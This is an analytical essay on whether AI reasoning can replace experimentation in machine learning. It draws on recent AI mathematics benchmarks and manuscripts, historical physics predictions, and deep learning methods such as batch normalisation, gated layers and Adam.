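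A group of mathematicians also tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported all the results. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. It also seemed to do better when the mathematicians encouraged it with phrases such as "You can do this", though they don't know why. Even in mathematics, they had to learn by experiment how to get good work from the model.

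DeBardeleben gives another example of an easy check, the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of connections and can reach any other point within a given number of steps. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. By 7 October 2026, people had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben says that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the burst. But a proposed network is easy to test, so one would expect quick guesses to succeed here.

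A result from February 2026 looks more like Ramanujan's work on partitions. Physicists wanted a formula for a quantity that determines how likely gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, are to scatter in a particular way. They worked out the cases of up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours, which the physicists checked. The first model's guess was impressive, but it started from examples that people had already calculated.

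### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Companies choose which of their successes to announce, so announcements can't show how often their systems fail. Epoch AI's tests are more useful for this. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very difficult problems with known answers in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, four of them in only one of the runs. Newer models have since solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems.

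*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, and four other recent models resolved none.

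One attempt here is a long working session in which the model could run code, search an offline library of mathematics papers and test pieces of its argument in Lean as often as its budget allowed. Astra's two successful attempts took 15 and 16 hours, so they may have involved many trials.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with more money. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the conjectures:

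| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. Much of that money went to failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures.

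Still, Astra doesn't seem to be guessing at random and occasionally getting lucky. It succeeded every time on two conjectures and never on those 56, which suggests that most of the problems were either within its reach or well beyond it. Its six disproofs of No. 74 also seem to contain three different arguments, though Adamczewski and Bloom have only looked at them briefly.

Conjecture No. 1 is the best case for insight. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that this fraction can be made as small as one likes.

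Searching for better sets could not have settled that, because a set that reached 10% would have left open the possibility that the limit was 9%, and so on. Astra needed a general argument, and it found one by constructing a sequence of grids of numbers with special properties and turning them into sets. It may have experimented with small cases during the 27 hours that its cheaper disproof took, but the final step required more than a table of examples.

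By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra in early August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 and provides a Lean proof of each. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

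Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI then changed its claim that none of the problems had seen progress for at least a decade. If those experts are right, the low number of attempts partly reflects work that other mathematicians had already done.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, is at the other extreme. OpenAI announced a solution in September, and DeBardeleben says it used as many as 10,000 AI agents. According to *“Matematicalipse”?* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

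The solution came with a Lean proof, but Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that it doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution. The checker worked correctly, but readers couldn't rely on it to verify the paper's argument.

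On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

Those three hours exclude the problems that produced no result. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours and the published families were the only successes, the model would have spent about 32 hours per family. The true figure could be higher if the model spent longer on problems it couldn't solve, or lower if OpenAI left out some correct but minor results.

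Checking has been slower. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At the end of November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the problems itself. If so, 4,000 would be an even less informative denominator. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

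An expert has to check the other 58%. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a recent contest in which 30 referees had to judge just 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. OpenAI's claims also keep growing. On 26 October, it announced a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has shown it only to a committee of physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

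### Insight, or practice that someone already paid for

One can read this record as evidence that AI systems now have insight. They solve in a few hours problems that defeated AlphaProof's predecessors or took AlphaProof days. A search through examples could not have produced Astra's disproof of Conjecture No. 1. The ordinary-language systems also managed without a proof checker at the olympiad, so they had to judge for themselves which lines of argument were sound.

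Another interpretation is that the trial and error moved into training. AlphaProof made an enormous number of attempts there, and the resulting network needed far fewer on each new problem. This was feasible because Lean checked every attempt automatically. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many attempts its newer models made in training, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for them.

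These readings are compatible as descriptions of how the system handles a new problem. Ramanujan also had years of practice, and nobody concludes from this that he lacked insight. But the readings differ on where the ability comes from, and so on whether it will appear in a field where the system hasn't had that practice.

AlphaProof provides a small test of this within mathematics. With the most training on variants, it solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It used the same network, search program and checker in all three. A general reasoning ability should have transferred better to combinatorics. But combinatorics problems may be harder to express in Lean, so this is only modest evidence for the second reading.

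The newer systems count somewhat against it. OpenAI's October manuscripts address open problems in number theory, algebra, geometry and mathematical physics. Training is unlikely to have covered anything very close to all of these problems, so what the model learned from it must have been fairly general, at least within mathematics.

### What each reading predicts for machine learning

If the systems have a general ability to see answers, their progress in mathematics should carry over to machine learning without much practice there. A model that can resolve an Erdős conjecture should also be able to predict whether a proposed change to a training set-up will help, or at least find a good set-up in far fewer training runs than an expert needs. It should do so even for expensive experiments unlike any in its training data.

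If the trials moved into training, progress should depend on how much time and computing each practice attempt takes. AI systems should improve first on machine learning problems that give a reliable score within seconds or minutes, such as making code run faster. They should improve more slowly where each score requires a long training run, and most slowly on questions about the largest models, where even well-funded companies can afford only a few trials.

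AlphaProof's main training used an average of about 86 seconds of chip time for each of its 80 million formal statements. Hugging Face's standard ablation takes about 288 chip-hours, or 12,000 times as much. The chip time for all of AlphaProof's main training would cover fewer than 7,000 such ablations. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

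DeBardeleben argues that AI is changing mathematics and software first because their whole cycle of proposing and testing can run inside a computer. Most machine learning experiments meet that condition too, but it isn't enough. Lean can certify that a proof holds in all cases, but no equivalent program can certify that a new machine learning method will work. A training run gives one noisy measurement of one method at one scale.

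Researchers can reduce the number of large experiments a model needs by letting it practise on very small networks, if what it learns there holds for larger ones. The model can also learn from the thousands of experiments that people have already published, much as Astra may have drawn on mathematicians' papers. These records are less useful than AlphaProof's because people seldom write up failed experiments, whereas AlphaProof also got feedback from Lean on its failed attempts. Some of the skill may also carry over from mathematics, since designing a good experiment takes careful reasoning too.

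So far, stronger AI hasn't led OpenAI's researchers to run fewer experiments. DeBardeleben cites the company's measurements from August 2026, which show a record number of experiments per active experimenter. The researchers had more computing power, and AI agents made experiments easier to set up, so they may also have been learning more from each one. But if thought was replacing some of their experiments, they were running others instead.

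## Physics predictions made from theory before the experiment

Physics is a closer precedent than mathematics for the claim that insight transfers to machine learning, because physicists also have to test their ideas by measurement, whereas a proof can settle a mathematical question. Theorists have sometimes correctly predicted results before anyone measured them, as with Neptune, the positron and the bending of light by gravity. They had a great deal of data each time, though Einstein, who predicted the bending of light, had less than the others.

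### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the 1840s, astronomers had more than 60 years of regular observations of it, as well as older ones by people who had mistaken it for a star. They also had Newton's law of gravitation, which had passed about 150 years of tests. Yet Uranus kept drifting from the orbit they calculated for it, even after they allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn.

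Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that an unseen planet was causing the errors in Uranus's predicted position, and used those errors to calculate where the planet was. Le Verrier sent his answer to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within 1 degree of where Le Verrier had predicted. He had a new chart of that part of the sky, so he only had to look for a point of light that wasn't on it.

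Le Verrier put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. A heavier planet further out would have pulled Uranus in nearly the same way during those decades, so the observations were good enough to locate Neptune in the sky but not to determine its orbit.

### The positron

By 1928, physicists had measured the electron's mass, charge and magnetism, and the fine detail of the light hydrogen emits. Paul Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. Very few equations satisfy both. The one Dirac found gave the electron's magnetism correctly to about 0.1%, and he did not have to put in any number by hand.

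Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron also allowed electrons to have negative energy, which had no obvious physical meaning. In 1930, Dirac proposed that electrons already fill nearly all of these negative-energy states, and that a gap among them would behave like a positively charged particle. He took this particle to be the proton, which is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron. J. Robert Oppenheimer objected that the electrons and protons in ordinary atoms would then destroy each other, and Hermann Weyl showed that the gap must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931, Dirac therefore predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge.

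Carl Anderson photographed a positron in August 1932 while studying cosmic rays in California. Its track curved in a magnetic field as a positive charge's would, and ran for more than 5 centimetres. A proton curving that sharply would have stopped after about 5 millimetres. Anderson wasn't testing Dirac's idea, so physicists would have found the positron without it. Still, theorists had already moved from the wrong particle, the proton, to the right one in about a year, without new experimental results, by reasoning from the known fact that atoms survive.

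### Einstein's wrong turn

In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths available. Einstein worked on the theory from 1907 to 1915. The hardest part was finding its field equations, which determine how much curvature a given arrangement of matter produces.

The historian of science John Norton agrees in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (2020) that Einstein had less empirical guidance for general relativity than in his earlier work. His most important evidence was the long-known fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration whatever their mass. But Einstein also insisted that any new theory conserve energy and momentum, and that it agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and unchanging. These two demands drew on more than two centuries of other people's measurements.

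Norton argues that the demands guided Einstein more reliably than his famous principles did. One principle was that uniform acceleration in empty space is equivalent to uniform gravity. Einstein weakened it when it clashed with the conservation of momentum in 1912. Another was that a body's inertia comes entirely from the other masses in the universe, which is not true in the finished theory. Norton thinks that, in general, judgements about how nature has to be rarely succeed when they are made independently of experience.

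Einstein's private calculations from 1912 and early 1913 survive in a notebook that Norton has gone through page by page. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had introduced him to the Riemann tensor, the standard measure of curvature. From it Einstein derived a simpler quantity, the Ricci tensor, which is a main ingredient of the correct equations of general relativity. To recover Newton's law, he had to remove three terms. He found a way to do so and wrote that the result was certain, but gave it up a few pages later.

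Einstein had assumed that when gravity is weak and unchanging, only one of the ten quantities that describe the geometry at each point can vary. This mistake was enough to defeat his attempt to get equations for gravity from the Riemann tensor, though Norton isn't certain it was the direct cause. Einstein tried two more ways of using the tensor and dropped both. In mid-1913, he and Grossmann published equations that didn't come from it.

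He then tested them on Mercury with another friend, Michele Besso. The point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun moves slowly around its orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but astronomers had observed about 45 more. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that Einstein first got 1,821 arcseconds and wrote "independently checked" beside it. He and Besso had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, which made the answer 100 times too large, and the theory's correct result was 18 arcseconds.

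Einstein said nothing publicly about the Mercury result and kept working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think that was rational, because a result of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, whereas 18 was merely disappointing. They may be right, but Einstein did not reason straight to the answer. He still preferred the wrong equations, even though he had the right mathematics in his notebook and the Mercury result had given him reason to doubt them.

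Einstein lost confidence in his equations in the autumn of 1915, when he discovered that they didn't handle rotation as he had believed and that his argument for their being the only possible ones was mistaken. That November, he submitted four papers in four weeks and corrected his new equations twice. The first version of the new equations was one he had rejected in his notebook.

Einstein later claimed that he could have found the field equations of general relativity only through a purely formal mathematical principle. Janssen and Renn (Physics Today, 2015) call such statements "highly misleading". They think he reached the equations by changing one component of his failed 1913 theory and keeping the rest of the framework, including its link to the conservation of energy and momentum. The surviving documents don't settle whether he made that change first or went back to the Riemann tensor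 first. But David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, was attempting a purely mathematical route in the same month, November 1915, and the proofs of his paper contain a theory that is in important ways closer to Einstein's 1913 version than to the final one.

### What the finished theory predicted

Once Einstein had the equations, there was nothing left to adjust. Mercury's extra movement on each orbit is

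6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a Mercury's average distance from the Sun, and e a measure of how elongated its orbit is. Astronomers had already measured all five. They give 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein did this calculation very quickly, to Hilbert's astonishment, partly because he had done a similar one with Besso.

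The theory also implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 4GM/(c²R), where R is the Sun's radius. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) gives the history of this prediction and its tests.

| | Mercury's extra movement per century | Bending of light at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's earlier theories | 18″ | 0.875″ |
| General relativity (1915) | 43″ | 1.75″ |
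| Measured | 45″ ± 5″, already known | 1.60″ ± 0.31″ and 1.98″ ± 0.12″, both in 1919 |

Only the bending of starlight by the Sun was a prediction, because the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein explained it. Einstein had published a figure of 0.875 arcseconds for the bending in 1911, and several teams went to the Crimea to test it during an eclipse in August 1914. The First World War broke out, Russia sent some of the astronomers home and interned others, and the weather was too bad for useful observations. Clear photographs would probably have contradicted Einstein's figure.

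British expeditions to Príncipe and Brazil made the 1919 measurements. They left out 19 plates from a second telescope in Brazil because its focus had changed. A 1979 reanalysis found that these plates also agreed with general relativity, though with a large margin of error. Eclipse measurements remained imprecise for decades, but radio astronomers have since confirmed the prediction to within a few hundredths of a percent.

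Even with his insight, Einstein had to try several sets of equations, but he could reject most of them at his desk by checking them against what physicists already knew. A machine learning theorist could do the same with published training results, as long as someone had already done the relevant runs.

### Vulcan, proton decay and supersymmetry

Le Verrier was the first to notice the problem with Mercury's orbit, in 1859. He put the discrepancy at about 38 arcseconds and attributed it to an unseen planet between Mercury and the Sun, just as he had attributed the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet. Astronomers called the new planet Vulcan, and several reported seeing it. Will says that eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 were still partly looking for it, but it did not exist. Le Verrier had trusted Newton's law in both cases, and he could not have known from his reasoning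 that the law was at fault in Mercury's.

In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, which treats three of the four known forces as aspects of a single force. It explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. It also implied that protons eventually decay, with an average lifetime of roughly 10²⁹ to 10³¹ years. Physicists can test this by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² of them, so at a lifetime of 10³⁰ years about 300 would decay every year. By the mid-1980s, a detector in an Ohio salt mine had ruled out the predicted rate for the main kind of decay. A larger detector in Japan has since raised the minimum lifetime for that decay above 10³⁴ years.

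Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. It would solve several theoretical problems, and many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of the partners soon after it began taking data in 2010. The collider found the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964, but no partners. This doesn't refute supersymmetry, because even its minimal version adds about 100 adjustable numbers to existing theory, and physicists can choose values that make the partners too heavy to detect.

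People remember the predictions of Neptune, the positron and general relativity because they came true, so these cases alone can't show that great theorists can be trusted to predict experimental results. Estimating how reliable such reasoning is would require a list of every serious prediction that theorists made on similar grounds, and nobody has compiled one. Adding three famous failures to the three successes doesn't produce a success rate of one half. But the failures do show that elegance and symmetry weren't enough for physicists to tell the good predictions from the bad ones in advance.

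A theory that is often wrong can still save work if its predictions are easy to check. Galle needed one evening to find Neptune, whereas the search for proton decay has taken decades and tens of thousands of tonnes of water.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Some people think that Einstein needed far more data than a better mind would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, illustrates this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of another universe in about 4.2 million bits. A new picture arrives every ten years. The people of Earth, who are much smarter than we are, spend the time between pictures working out what physics could have produced them, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

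Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking out one law from 1,024 equally likely ones therefore takes at least 10 bits. But a picture with millions of bits could in principle distinguish among far more laws than anyone has proposed, so he considers the limit too generous to matter much.

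Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar claim in a discussion there. He thought that almost any video a few minutes long would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too, and that scientists needed experiments mainly to convince one another. He argued that a program simulating general relativity would be short, probably under 10,000 bits if one ignores how long it takes to run, and he doubted that any other theory nearly as simple would fit the video. He was describing an ideal reasoner and didn't claim that anyone could build one.

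The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that the video may not contain the necessary information. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly approaching. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, apparently by mistake, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) A slight draught would move them much more. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls and a very delicate balance shielded from air currents.

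Extra frames don't help much either, since after 2,000 frames of a falling apple, the next one contains almost nothing new. Yudkowsky himself says that redundant data adds no information, so he and titotal agree on the principle but disagree about how much information a particular video contains.

titotal seems to me to be right about gravity. For an apple near the Earth, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by around one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Habryka suggested that pictures of the night sky would help because they show gravity bending light. But Will notes that the Sun bends light from stars 90 degrees away from it by only 4 thousandths of an arcsecond, and an ordinary camera's pixels are thousands of times coarser than that. Even professional astronomers at the Lick Observatory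 found no bending when they examined their eclipse photographs from 1900 and 1918.

Preferring simpler laws doesn't make up for the missing information. The law "everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared" fits the apple's motion perfectly. It is simpler than a law about masses attracting each other, which also requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture, so a reasoner that preferred the simplest adequate law would choose the wrong one. titotal adds that the video would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship.

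Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious than the claim titotal attacks, because thinking of a theory is much easier than having grounds to believe it. Watching objects collide and swing for a few minutes might also be enough to work out Newton's laws of motion, though not his law of gravitation. But someone who wants to skip an experiment needs to know which of the theories that fit the existing data is true. If several fit equally well, being cleverer only helps a researcher design a better experiment to tell them apart.

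### Does a neural network meet the same conditions?

The successful predictions had some things in common that made reasoning unusually powerful, and a trained neural network shares them only in part.

Einstein's theory had no free parameter he could adjust to get 43 arcseconds, so the agreement was evidence for it. Supersymmetry has enough adjustable numbers to fit almost any result. At 16 bits each, the 3 billion parameters of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 take up 48 billion bits, nearly five million times Habryka's estimate for general relativity. In the same discussion, Habryka remarked that machine learning produces models with far longer descriptions than the theories of mathematicians and physicists. He regarded this as a weakness of current models and expected more capable systems to produce shorter ones.

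That comparison is a little unfair, because researchers choose a design, some data and a training procedure rather than the 3 billion numbers themselves, and the program that specifies these choices can be quite short. But running that program is the experiment. The short description also leaves out the training data, which is enormous and can't be derived from first principles.

Dirac had few equations to choose from because his had to hold for every observer moving at constant speed. Neural networks also have exact symmetries. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry identifies which sets of parameters are equivalent, but not how well any of them will score. No known exact symmetry of human language would rule out all but a few ways of training a model on it.

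The Sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's mass, and the planets are far apart in nearly empty space. Astronomers could therefore calculate each planet's small effect on Mercury's orbit and subtract the total from the observed precession, which left the 43 arcseconds per century that Newtonian gravity couldn't explain. Researchers usually can't separate the influences on a training run this way, because the effect of one change often depends on the others.

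A neural network is easier to isolate than a planet because it runs inside a computer. Researchers can record every parameter at every step, or repeat the run with one thing changed. Experiments on small networks are therefore very informative, but their results are no easier to derive from theory.

Some complex systems are still predictable. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can calculate their individual paths, but a simple formula gives the pressure from the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. The formula works because the differences in their motion average out. Some properties of large neural networks might be predictable for the same reason, depending on the network's mathematics and its training data.

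## Deep learning methods that worked before they were explained

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and its history is a more direct test than physics of whether thought could replace much of the experimenting. If it could, we would expect some methods to have been worked out on paper before anyone trained a network with them. Some were, including the LSTM and the usual rules for choosing a network's starting parameters. But researchers adopted several of the field's most popular methods because they worked, and either explained them later, explained them wrongly, or never explained them.

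### Batch normalisation

Each unit in a network combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result. Batch normalisation rescales these results during training. For each unit, the method finds the mean μ and variance σ² of its values across a batch of examples. It then replaces each value x with

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a unit's values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the fraction turns them into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the rescaling if that helps.

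Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) arrived at the method in *Batch Normalization* through an argument. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are also changing, so the distribution of its inputs keeps shifting. They called this "internal covariate shift" and reasoned that layers would learn faster if their inputs were more stable. The argument alone was not enough, because in their first experiments they calculated the normalisation outside the training step and the model diverged. The finished method matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

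Other researchers accepted the explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying the problem of internal covariate shift and proposes another way to remove it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation works by making layers' inputs more stable. They trained an ordinary image network, one with batch normalisation, and one with random noise added after each normalisation. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in the ordinary network. If stability explained the method's success, the noisy network should have trained badly, but it did nearly as well as the one with batch normalisation and no noise, and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training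 at all.

They also tried a broader definition of the shift, based on how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. (The gradient gives the direction to move each parameter during training and how steeply the error changes in that direction.) Batch normalisation often increased the shift by this measure. In a 25-layer network with no non-linear units, the normalised version learned far better than the ordinary one, even though it had a great deal of shift and the ordinary one had almost none.

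Santurkar and colleagues think batch normalisation works because it makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters move, so training can safely take larger steps. They measured this effect and proved a version of it for a single layer. They also found that other kinds of normalisation, which don't stabilise the inputs, worked about as well, and suggested that the method's success was "somewhat serendipitous".

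Their account hasn't settled why batch normalisation works either. Researchers have since found that training often drives the sharpness of the error up to the limit the step size allows, which a simple explanation based on smoothness doesn't predict. Others have argued that batch normalisation helps very deep networks by making them behave at first like shallow ones. In 2025, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues reported that Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, train just as well when a simple squashing function replaces their normalisation layers. Batch normalisation remains common in image networks, while language models mostly use related methods that don't depend on the rest of the batch.

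Ioffe and Szegedy's reasoning led them to batch normalization, a very good candidate, even though their explanation for why it would work was probably wrong. Their insight helped them propose the method, but anyone who accepted it on their argument alone would have trusted it for what was probably the wrong reason.

### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

Part of each layer in a Transformer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, sets any negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Setting negatives to zero is an activation function called ReLU. A gated layer replaces the first multiplication with two separate ones, xW and xV. It applies an activation function to xW and multiplies the result by xV, number by number, so each number in one scales the matching number in the other.

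*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared eight versions of the Transformer's feed-forward layer. The gated versions use three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made them a third narrower to keep the parameter count and computation the same. The table gives the loss on held-out text for six of the eight versions, with the run-to-run spread in brackets.

| Layer | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
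|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the baseline) | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| Gated, no activation function | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| Gated, Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| Gated, GELU (GEGLU) | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

The gain from gating is much larger than the baseline's spread. After the shorter runs, GEGLU beat the baseline by 0.055, about 11 times that spread. The smaller differences are harder to reason about. GELU without a gate clearly beat ReLU in the short runs but lost that lead in the long ones. Swish did slightly worse than ReLU on its own but was among the best inside a gate, so someone who had tested it only without a gate could easily have discarded it.

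Shazeer offered no explanation for the results and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". He could joke about this because the experiment took little compute. At his reported 0.15 seconds per step, a long run took about 22 hours, and all the training behind his full version of this table would have taken about 11 days on one cluster of 32 processor cores.

Researchers had some reason to try gating in Transformers. In 2016, Yann Dauphin and colleagues had used it in a different kind of language model and argued that it gives the gradient an easier path back through the network. But their argument didn't establish that gating would outperform the usual layer in a Transformer given the same compute.

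SwiGLU is now standard in openly available language models, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the reasons for its advantage as unclear. The paper offers a partial explanation based on the condition number, which is the ratio between the speeds at which a network fits the fastest and slowest patterns in its training data. The higher this number is, the more steps training needs. Lyu, Xu and colleagues calculate that gating lowers it from the order of n/d to n/d² in a simple two-layer network, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs in each.

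This calculation assumes random inputs and a network so wide that its parameters barely move during training. Language models have many layers, learn from text, and change a great deal during training. Still, in experiments that included the small language model GPT-2, Lyu and colleagues found that gating mainly speeds up training and does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and new data. So they may well have found part of the reason gating works. But they were explaining a result that was already known, and Shazeer could not have used their theory to predict which variant in his table would perform best.

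### Adam and the three slopes

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. The simplest one moves each parameter by a fixed multiple of its gradient g. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. It corrects both averages for starting at zero, then subtracts α·m/(√v + ε) from the parameter. Here α sets the step size, and β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly past gradients lose weight in the averages. Dividing by √v makes parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

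Kingma and Ba built Adam by combining the optimisers AdaGrad, which has a strong theoretical basis, and RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton had presented in an unpublished lecture. They also gave a proof that, for convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl, Adam's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. They acknowledged that the proof didn't apply to neural networks, whose error isn't shaped that way, and justified using Adam on them because it worked in their experiments.

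Adam's convergence proof was wrong even for convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof assumes Adam's effective step size never grows, but the step size grows whenever v, the running average of squared gradients, shrinks fast enough. In the paper's counterexample, a single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the error repeats the cycle C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The slopes in each cycle add up to more than zero, so the best choice is x = −1.

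Take C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, it goes through the values 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07:

| Slope | √v | Adam's move, in units of α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

Adam moves x by about +0.68 in each cycle and ends at x = 1, the worst possible point. The simplest optimiser would move it by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, in the right direction. Adam fails because the one large slope also makes v large, which cancels most of that slope's effect on x.

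A β₂ of 0.1 is far from what people use, but Reddi and colleagues proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge. That condition covers nearly all settings used in practice, including the β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 of GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. They proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the effective step size can't grow.

The discovery changed practice very little. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) note that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees, and that the original Adam paper has nearly 250,000 citations. Their paper, *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, also extends the counterexample to every choice of β₁ and β₂, using slopes no larger than 3.

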